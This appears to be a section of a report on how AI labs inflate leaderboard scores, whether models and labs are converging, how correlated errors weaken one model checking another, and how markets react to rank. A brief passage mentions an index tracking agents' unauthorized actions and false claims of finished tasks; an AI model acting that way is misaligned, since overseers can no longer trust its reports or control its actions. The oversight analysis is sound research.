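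The Bradley-Terry formula gives the approximate size of a standard deviation. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, it is

347 / √(number of votes)

in rating points, ignoring ties and any uncertainty about the opponents. That makes 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on Arena's leaderboard, and about 6 after 3,000. The expected inflation from luck alone is then:

| Equally good variants | Standard deviations | Points, 1,000 votes each | Points, 3,000 votes each |
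|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

On Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth, so 22 points would be a large gain. Testing 50 variants instead of 27 adds little to the inflation, while collecting more votes for each variant reduces it considerably. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

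*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger estimates from a simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena reasonably objected that these estimates depend on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. Gaining 50 points from twenty variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and gaining 100 from ten would require about 65. Luck doesn't produce that much variation at 1,000 votes, so most of it would have to come from real differences between the variants.

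Those differences affect how to judge the practice. If the variants' true ratings also had a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of 27 would score about 31 points above the average variant. Half of that lead would be luck, and half would come from voters really preferring that variant. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help labs find their best model. That is reasonable for the half that reflects real preference, as long as Arena's voters want what other users want.

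Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the live site without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the error margins overlapped. The margins were about 21 points either way, and if they are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The gap is therefore ordinary noise, as LMArena maintained, but a lab can still gain from that noise by submitting a model twice and keeping the higher score.

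The team submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. A gap of 38 points would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version. Both versions had been candidates for release and had scored highly in Cohere's internal tests.

The inflation from luck shrinks as new people vote. If Arena pools 1,000 private votes with 2,000 fresh ones, an initial inflation of 22 points falls to about 7, and with 9,000 fresh votes to about 2. If Arena discards the private votes, the inflation disappears at once. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has marked the score of any privately tested model as "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. This goes further than Arena's first proposal, which covered only labs that had tested more than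 ten models in parallel. But the score can still appear on the day of release, when luck inflates it most.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every private result and limiting each lab to a few variants at a time, such as three. Arena has done neither. Its policy as of autumn 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets labs test several variants and withdraw any of them before the vote is complete, but labs can't stop the test of a model that is already public.

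### Submitting the same model twice

A lab can benefit from luck even without private tests, by publicly entering near-identical models and letting the highest-scoring one represent it. Hays and colleagues studied this case, in which every entry and every score is visible.

Suppose ten labs each enter one model and all ten are equally good. Each lab has a 10% chance of coming first. If one lab enters five copies of its model instead of one, it owns five of the 14 models and its chance rises to 36%. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. The copies also compete with everyone and change all the ratings slightly, which can help or hurt the lab a little. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and votes, an extra copy helps whenever the model has a reasonable chance of winning and its maker isn't already sure to win.

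The small score gaps on Arena make this worthwhile. If the top model beats the twentieth 58% of the time, the two are about 56 points apart, or 3 points per place on average. A standard deviation of 11 points then equals three or four places. After 10,000 votes, the standard deviation is still about 3.5 points, or roughly one place.

Hays and colleagues simulated the effect of adding copies of a model by generating votes from Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026, which they treated as the true values. One extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. Copies helped most when a model's score was close to several others, and in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had no more than about 30 votes. These gains are in plain rank order, and many would appear as ties in the rank spreads that Arena now publishes.

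Their remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank, asks each lab to rank its own models before the results are known. No model may then score higher than any model its maker ranked above it. Suppose a lab enters two copies, A and B, and ranks A first. If votes give A 1,505 points and B 1,520, the rule lowers B to 1,505. If A gets 1,520 and B 1,505, both scores stand. Either way, the lab's best score is A's, the same as if it had entered A alone. Arena wouldn't need to know that the two were copies, which it often couldn't find out without access to a model's internals.

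If labs report the order truthfully, the rule can't increase the largest error in the ratings. But a lab may have a reason to misreport it. For example, it might have a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one that could come first among open models. If it lists the closed model first and the votes happen to underrate that model, the open model loses points too. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each leaderboard, which removes this problem. In another version, Arena would ignore a lab's order wherever the votes already separate two models clearly. Neither version stops a lab from privately choosing a variant that scored well by chance, so Arena would also have to base the published rating on new votes.

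People outside the labs can distort a vote-based ranking too. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulation could move models by many places and proposed safeguards. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

### Llama 4: a model made for the voters

The best-known dispute over an Arena score began in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. A different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, reached second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many people assumed the two versions were the same, then noticed that the released one didn't write in the same expressive style, full of emoji.

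Arena said in a statement that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves, and added the released version to the site. That version came 32nd, according to the news site Skila AI.

The experimental model did win its votes. A drop of thirty places is probably too large to be mostly luck, so Meta seems to have built what Arena's voters liked. The model's name included the word "experimental", but people were misled because the score appeared to belong to a model they could download. Arena now requires a lab that wants a score before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version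 differs.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, made a broader admission. He told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Suppose one variant scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and another scores 60 and 80. Each averages 70, but a table with the better score for each subject shows 80 and 80, which neither model can achieve. If Meta presented such results as one model's, this was deceptive in a way that merely tuning a model for Arena is not.

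Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had instead attributed other people's failure to reproduce the scores to differences between cloud services, according to the aggregator Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. LeCun's account seems more credible. He was leaving to found his own company and had fallen out with Meta over its research strategy, but he was also admitting to something that reflected badly on an organization in which he held a senior post.

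### Preparing for the test

A lab can also tune a model to Arena's voters without entering a special version, if it has enough of their questions. Labs that serve their own models collect every question Arena sends them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. LMArena countered that open models' share was 40.9%. Most of that gap arose because the audit had counted separately the models whose makers publish more than the weights. Adding their 8.9% brings the audit's figure to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

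Past prompts help a lab because some of them are submitted again. Of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% were submitted again word for word in January. Arena uses a filter to limit how often the most common prompts count. The filter, which Arena strengthened in July 2025, removes around 10% of votes.

To measure how much training on Arena data helps, the Cohere-led team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the total amount of training stayed the same. The team tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o chose between each copy's answer and one from Llama 3.1 8B.

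| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while knowledge of academic subjects didn't improve. *The Leaderboard Illusion* presents this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model learned the peculiarities of the test. LMArena objected that the experiment had no human voters, so it couldn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. The audit team relied on ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that correlation describes models in general and may well not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompt to please the same kind of judge.

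MMLU is also a poor check on whether the gain was real, because a model can become much better at answering open-ended questions without learning any more law or chemistry. A better check would be a new set of real requests from people who don't use Arena. Without one, the experiment shows that Arena data helps with Arena-like questions, but not how much of the improvement other users would notice.

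Fixed benchmarks have a similar problem. A lab can train on the test task or, more seriously, let the test questions into its training data, which is known as contamination. If a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can rarely tell which has happened.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* examines how many of a benchmark's tasks a lab would have to train on to rank first. The answer depends on how the benchmark combines task results. Suppose a model scores 60 on each of ten tasks, its only rival scores 75 on each, and training on a task's data raises the model's score on that task to 100. If the benchmark ranks models by average score, training on four tasks is enough, because it raises the model's average to 76. If it ranks them by number of tasks won, the lab has to train on six, because winning a task by 25 points counts no more than winning it by one.

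Real leaderboards behave in much the same way. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the typical model would have to train on 13 tasks to reach first place by average score and on 22 by mean win rate. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the figures are 16 and 44.5. These calculations assume that training on a task brings first place on it, and they don't show that any lab has done this. Mean win rate is the hardest of the scoring rules to rig in these calculations, although in Donahue and Raghavan's model a win rate pushed strong newcomers to copy their rivals' profiles.

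### Faulty yardsticks

Some errors come from the test itself. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a computer's command line. One of its measures, "steerability", at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it would score zero. A model that made no mistakes earned no credit. On 30 September Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could judge. Its measure of command-line errors had a similar flaw and also counted some correct commands as failures. Arena fixed this two weeks later, and many models changed rank.

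Arena found two voter biases when it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in 2026. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier answers in the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

Changes in what people ask can also make a rating out of date. The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that Arena retired between those dates has no votes on the newer mix. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues found that withdrawing one halfway through such a shift changed the order of the others. They counted 205 models that had almost stopped receiving votes, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Arena has since published a full list and now gives extra weight to models' rarer comparisons,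 which widens the error margins so that they better reflect the uncertainty in the ratings.

None of these faults requires dishonesty by a lab, but each gives a lab that optimizes for the score a reason to build the wrong kind of system, such as an agent that is good at correcting its mistakes but makes many of them.

### Does a high rank mean good work?

A leaderboard ranks models against each other, so the top model could be mediocre even if no scores were inflated. To measure absolute performance, the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

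In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. The two newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

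Two models with almost the same benchmark score can therefore differ a great deal at work, even if neither score is inflated. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks and real work diverge. Benchmarks tend to compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and to use tasks that are easy to grade. Labs also sometimes train models for the benchmark, and only this is score inflation. Epoch's tasks all come from one organization, so a law firm or a hospital might find a different gap.

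First place depends on the choice of tasks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also puts GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. The overall rank would mislead a company that buys a model to write code, even if every score were accurate.

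An overall rank can also conceal how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, which Artificial Analysis measures with its AA-Omniscience test. In November 2026, the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, then second on its Intelligence Index, gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly and declined to answer the rest. In October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 but only 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which was then in first place, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Small differences mean little because the models ran at different effort settings, but the gap between the two Gemini models and the other two is large.

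A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank two models equally if each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly. But if one guessed on 59% of the remaining 40 questions and the other on 4%, the first would give about 24 wrong answers and the second about two. The Intelligence Index rewards a low rate of wrong guesses, but this counts for only 5% of the score, so a model can make up the lost points elsewhere.

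### Inflated scores and safety

Unreliable answers can do harm, but a model's guessing rate is a poor test of whether it is dangerous. Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, is somewhat closer to such a test. It tracks unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task in people's real sessions with agents. The audits of Arena's chat votes don't apply to the index, so it is unclear how well it resists score inflation.

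The size of a lab's score inflation is also weak evidence of its attitude to safety. Meta could have entered 27 variants on Arena without cancelling any safety tests, and a lab that didn't inflate its scores could have rushed its safety checks. Work on scores might take effort away from safety if the same staff did both, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers who neglect tasks they aren't rewarded for, but votes and benchmark results don't show how a lab divides its staff.

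Inflated scores could still make racing worse. A lab that sees a competitor 22 points ahead may hurry its next release to close the gap, even if the competitor gained the whole lead by testing 27 variants and picking the one that scored highest by chance. Finding out whether labs do this would require knowing when they changed their release dates, how long they tested and what they knew about their rivals at the time.

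## Data on whether AI models and labs are becoming alike

In the game-theory models, labs could converge or specialize, depending on what they are good at making and what is rewarded. To see what has happened in practice, Raman and colleagues analysed Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organizations. They used eight categories of request with ratings going back to 2024, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and instruction following.

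### Scores are moving closer together

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model, averaged across categories, shrank by 53%. Its lead over the 20th shrank by 61%, and over the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the crowding near the top doesn't come only from a few labs releasing many versions.

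The gaps between top models' ratings would shrink somewhat even if no lab caught up, because Arena keeps adding models. If ratings follow a bell curve of fixed width, increasing the number of models from 100 to 400 narrows the gap between first and tenth place by about 18%, and between first and 50th by about 27%. Growth of that size would explain less than half of the falls that Raman and colleagues report.

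Customers have also spread out across developers and models. Raman and colleagues measured this on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. They calculated an "effective number" of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Two companies with half the traffic each count as two, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.2. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers grew 2.7-fold, and that of models 2.4-fold. Customers might be picking models for their different strengths, or treating them as interchangeable and choosing on price. OpenRouter carries only part of the market, and software chooses the model for some of its traffic.

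### Strengths and weaknesses

To separate profile from level, Raman and colleagues took each developer's highest-rated model and split its rating in each category into four parts:

rating = overall average + developer effect + category effect + remainder

Suppose lab A scores 1,520 in coding and 1,480 in writing, while lab B scores 1,480 and 1,460. A averages 30 points more than B, and coding scores average 30 points more than writing scores. Removing both differences leaves A with a remainder of +5 in coding and −5 in writing, and B with the reverse. If B then gained 30 points in both categories, the labs would have the same average level but keep their different profiles.

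Of the 104 developer-category remainders, 29 kept the same sign in every quarter and 75 changed sign at least once. Anthropic's models, for example, were always weaker in English than their other ratings would predict, and Cohere's were always stronger in creative writing. If the signs were random, like coin tosses, even one of the 104 would be unlikely to stay the same for eleven quarters. A lab may keep the same top model for more than one quarter, which makes its signs less likely to change, but some of these strengths and weaknesses seem to be real.

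Larger remainders mean that a developer is more specialized. Their average size first rose and later fell, both among developers present throughout and among all developers. Labs have therefore been converging recently in profile as well as in level, though their profiles are still some way from identical.

Raman and colleagues also compared developers in pairs. The average cosine between their profiles was −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 they got by shuffling the remainders among developers at random. They take this as a sign that there is no common profile, but their method makes such an average almost inevitable. Removing the category effect makes the remainders in each category add up to zero, so if one lab is relatively strong in a category, at least one other must be relatively weak. With 20 labs whose profiles were equally pronounced, the average cosine would have to be −1/19,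 or −0.053. Individual pairs are more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar profiles, with relative strengths in instruction following and long queries, while Google and Meta were both relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations.

For the same reason, this method can't detect a shift that all the labs make together. If every lab moved effort from creative writing to coding, the category effect would absorb the change. Yet a shared measure seems most likely to cause this kind of conformity.

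### Do labs catch up where they trail?

Raman and colleagues next looked at 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top model. The new model improved by an extra 4.8 points in a category for every 10 points by which the old model had trailed the best rival there. The relationship was clearly positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

Regression to the mean could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a model's true coding rating is 1,500, but unlucky votes put it at 1,490. It then seems to trail a rival at 1,520 by 30 points instead of 20. If the lab's next model is no better but is accurately rated at 1,500, the lab appears to have gained 10 points in a category where it had seemed unusually far behind.

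Correcting for this error, using the uncertainty that Arena reports for each rating, hardly changed the result. Raman and colleagues also split 116,257 votes from 2025 at random into two halves, rated every model separately in each half, and treated the second rating as if it belonged to a new model. The models were the same in both halves, so any catching up was luck, and it came to about 1 point for every 10, far below 4.8. Luck in the voting is therefore probably not the main explanation, although these votes covered only three of the eight categories.

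The check doesn't rule out luck in training. A lab might build a model that is worse at mathematics than its models usually are, perhaps because it chose poor data. Its next model will probably be closer to the lab's usual standard, whether or not the lab has looked at its rivals. More votes wouldn't reveal this, because the weak model's low score would be accurate.

Another of their results suggests that rivals matter less than the headline figure implies. A lab can trail because its own model is weak or because a rival's is strong, and Raman and colleagues estimated the two effects separately. With the lab's old rating held constant, a rival rated 10 points higher was associated with a new model rated 0.8 points lower, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If labs were chasing the leader in each category, they should have improved more when the rival was stronger. The data don't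 rule out a modest effect of this kind, up to about 1.5 points.

Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused any of these patterns. Competition and model development change together, and there are no unranked frontier labs to use as a comparison group.

### The same mistakes

Arena's categories are broad, so two models with equal ratings in mathematics might fail on different problems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the individual answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had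 ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on errors, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. On Helm, agreement on errors was only about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, but about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) also found only a small family effect among 15 newer models. On a mix of standard tests, their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a company's model family and 0.46 between families.

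Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a formula that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of them if their mistakes are unrelated (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The study compares stronger models with weaker ones, so it shows a trend over time only if later models are similar for the same reasons.

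Models might also fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two models get every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Each scores 50%, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts they will agree half the time, but they always agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a baseline that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

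Goel and colleagues found that difficulty made little difference. The disagreement is partly about what counts as difficulty. Jo and colleagues estimated it from the models' own results. If all the models share a weakness, this method counts the questions that expose it as hard, which makes the models look independent. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, even these seemed unrelated, and the correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models. They conclude that the Helm data can't show whether the models are really alike. On the more varied Hugging Face data, models clustered by origin, which they take as evidence of some real similarity.

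One way out is to let people decide which questions are hard. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, each of which 100 people had answered. Nine models from seven families served as judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

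9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The corresponding figure for the human annotators was 5.8. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of that shortfall, or 14% with a finer scale. The models therefore share errors that people don't naturally make, at least on this kind of question.

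Correlated errors don't always reveal a shared flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The paper measures error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, so if three excellent forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, although none of them made a mistake.

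Shared mistakes matter for safety because developers increasingly use one AI model to check another. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, though the Llama model was more accurate.

Using a model from another company to check a model's work may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared the verdicts of pairs of open-weight models on the same claims, which they read from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the two models still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with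 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, the different-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

How often two checkers accept the same false claim depends on their accuracy as well as on how correlated their errors are. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. A lab that improves its model can make it a better checker even if its remaining errors become more like those of other models.

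### The same answers to open questions

Good models have to agree on most multiple-choice questions, because each has one right answer, but they are free to differ when asked for a poem or a slogan. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 such open-ended requests. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

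Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But answers to the same request will be more alike than answers to different requests, whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is smaller against this baseline but still present.

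Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse. Neither team collected answers from people, who may also often compare time to a river.

Studies disagree on whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that when models were asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between different companies' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over three years. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found the opposite on three measures for 2024 to 2026, with each model's answers becoming more like its own other answers and less like other models'. The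 paper also found that models share much of their content but differ in how they open and close an answer, so both findings could be true if ideas are converging while style is not.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) found that among 58 models from six large providers, later releases gave more conventional one-word answers. When the study compared small models and flagships separately, the correlation with release date fell from −0.27 to −0.12, which could be chance. A trend like this can easily depend on which models a study includes.

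### What else could make models alike

Better models may agree more because more of their answers are right. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from OpenAI and Google score the same texts. On a measure that required counting specific items, the correlation between the two companies' scores rose from 0.37 to 0.61 with newer models, largely because both companies' models had learned to count properly. This kind of convergence is harmless and can happen without a leaderboard, but it can't explain agreement on wrong answers.

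Shared training data could make models more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* points out that the major models all learn from large parts of the public internet, and so from the same facts, framings and errors. Post-training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, seems to add to this. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a review of earlier research, names it as the most consistently identified cause of less varied output. Goel and colleagues likewise found a stronger link between accuracy and shared mistakes in models trained to follow instructions. A leaderboard would most plausibly have an effect during post-training, since developers use it to make answers that people prefer. But labs would probably do that for their customers even if Arena didn't exist.

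Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. The new model can pick up the other's mistakes and turns of phrase, so two labs could end up with similar models even if one of them never looked at a ranking. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI-generated text in the training data might explain the overlaps they found, but they couldn't test this because companies keep their data secret. The phrase that DeepSeek-V3 shares with GPT-4o could equally come from advertisements in both models' training data.

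A closer match is harder to explain by shared web data. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Some direct link seems likely, though the figure doesn't show what it was. Timing could help test for distillation, because a student model should resemble the version of its teacher that existed when it was trained more than it resembles later versions.

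Staff who change employers take methods with them, which could also make labs' models more alike. Comparing two labs' models before and after a team moved between them could test this. Common hardware could have a similar effect by making the same designs cheap for everyone. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on errors by about 8 percentage points. However, preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive.

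### Do labs release at the same time?

When AI labs release models often, many releases fall close together by chance. If five labs each release a model every eight weeks, on unrelated schedules, about two-thirds of all releases will fall within a week of a release by one of the other four. In November 2024 Google and OpenAI took first place on Arena from each other within days, which looks like deliberate timing but could also be chance.

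A test of whether labs' release dates cluster would have to compare the real calendar with many artificial ones, made by shifting each lab's dates at random. Even a clear excess of close releases could have a cause other than labs reacting to each other, such as a new generation of chips that reaches them all at the same time. Raman and colleagues use release dates to measure improvement and don't test whether the dates cluster. The most convincing evidence would be internal documents showing that a lab moved a planned release after learning of a rival's date.

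### An Active Share for models

Active Share is based on what a fund owns, so the nearest equivalent for AI labs would compare how they divide computing power and researchers among projects. Labs don't publish that information. Scores are more like a fund's returns, so the profiles Raman and colleagues measured are closer to tracking error.

Outsiders could calculate a version of Active Share from models' answers. Suppose rivals' models compare time to a river in 80% of their combined answers, to a sculptor in 10% and to a thief in 10%. A model that answers "river" 90% of the time and "sculptor" 10% differs from them by 10, 0 and 10 percentage points. Its Active Share is half the sum of those differences, or 10%. A model that answers "river" 40% of the time and "train" 60% has an Active Share of 60%.

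The choice of index would matter as much as it does for funds. An average of all public models would include hundreds of small ones that no frontier lab regards as a rival, while an average of the top five would change with every release. The measure would also need to allow for randomness, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* does this by comparing the distance between models with the distance between one model's own answers.

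A high Active Share would not prove that a model is good, because a model that answered every factual question wrongly would still score close to 100% if no other model gave the same wrong answers. For questions with a right answer, the useful measure is how often a model is right when its rivals are wrong. That is what a customer gains by consulting a second model and what a safety team needs from a model that checks another's work.

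## Whether investors, customers and the press reward rank

A leaderboard can push labs to conform, gamble or inflate their scores only if somebody rewards them for their rank. Researchers often assume that somebody does. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* (2025), Reiter wrote that high positions were worth real money, especially from investors, but gave no figures. Hays and colleagues assume that a lab gains by having the top model on some leaderboard, such as one for all models, open-weight models, or models below a certain price.

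The claim is hard to test because a better model usually ranks higher and is also more useful. Customers who switch to it may have looked at the leaderboard, or they may just have tried the model.

### Share prices after a release

The Chinese company Zhipu AI had the highest-scoring open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2, until its rival Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that Zhipu's share price fell 35.1% between the close on 15 July and the close on 17 July. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 3.1%.

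Lost rank probably doesn't fully explain the fall in Zhipu's shares, because shares in MiniMax, a Chinese lab that had not held first place, fell 17.1%. Zhipu and MiniMax both depend mainly on their models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi publish open-weight models too but have large businesses elsewhere, and their shares moved by −0.7%, −1.3% and +3.9%. Taboga thinks investors were reacting to the arrival of another credible supplier near the frontier. If so, Zhipu's shares would have fallen even if Kimi K3 had scored a point less than GLM-5.2. Over the same days, companies reported earnings, semiconductor shares fell more widely and the war between the United States and Iran escalated. Taboga doesn't try to separate the effects of these events.

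The reaction to an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, had more to do with price. In January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, but it cost $0.55 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), compared with $15 for o1-preview. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs use, lost 17.0% of its value because investors thought labs might need fewer of them. DeepSeek published R1's benchmark scores on 20 January. Share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had started using the model and outsiders had analysed it, which suggests that investors were not reacting to the scores alone.

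Studies of many releases have found that investors care about frontier models, but haven't shown that they care about rank. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, sorted listed companies by how closely their share prices had followed the growth of AI use. In the five days around a frontier provider's release, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjustment for standard risk factors. Other releases had weaker effects. The comparison treats all frontier providers alike, so it can't show whether investors value first place more than second.

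Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied how American bond yields moved around 47 model releases. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open-weight one. Neither a model's Arena score nor its distance from the best model made a meaningful difference. But bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, so a lab could profit from its rank without affecting them.

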